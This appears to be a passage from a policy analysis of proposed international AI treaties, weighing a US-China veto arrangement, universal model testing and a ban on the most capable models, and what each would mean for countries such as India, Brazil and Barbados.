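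Power would be unequal too. The United States and China would each have a veto and could amend the treaty without a vote by the other members, although the council's members would also pay for its regular budget. Chinese state media and commentators already suspect American motives. In July, according to Asia Times, they said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. Making China an equal partner might reassure Beijing, but the proposal would offer much less to India or Brazil.

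Universal testing would burden every developer less than a ban, but it would also affect them unevenly. A closed developer whose model failed the tests could add filters and sell it a few weeks later. Users can remove the filters from an open model, so its developer might have to keep it closed or not release it at all. This inequality is easier to defend than freezing developers in their current ranking, because it follows from a real difference in risk.

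Under a ban, countries with no important AI developer would give up the least in the short run. A ban could suit them well, because they share the danger from a superintelligence but would own no part of it. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres wants countries exposed to the technology to have a say in decisions about it. Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. The draft agreement could allow such pools under supervision, mainly for running existing models. But Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the opportunity to build AI on its own terms, as well as to test and use it. The ban would take away that opportunity for the most capable models.
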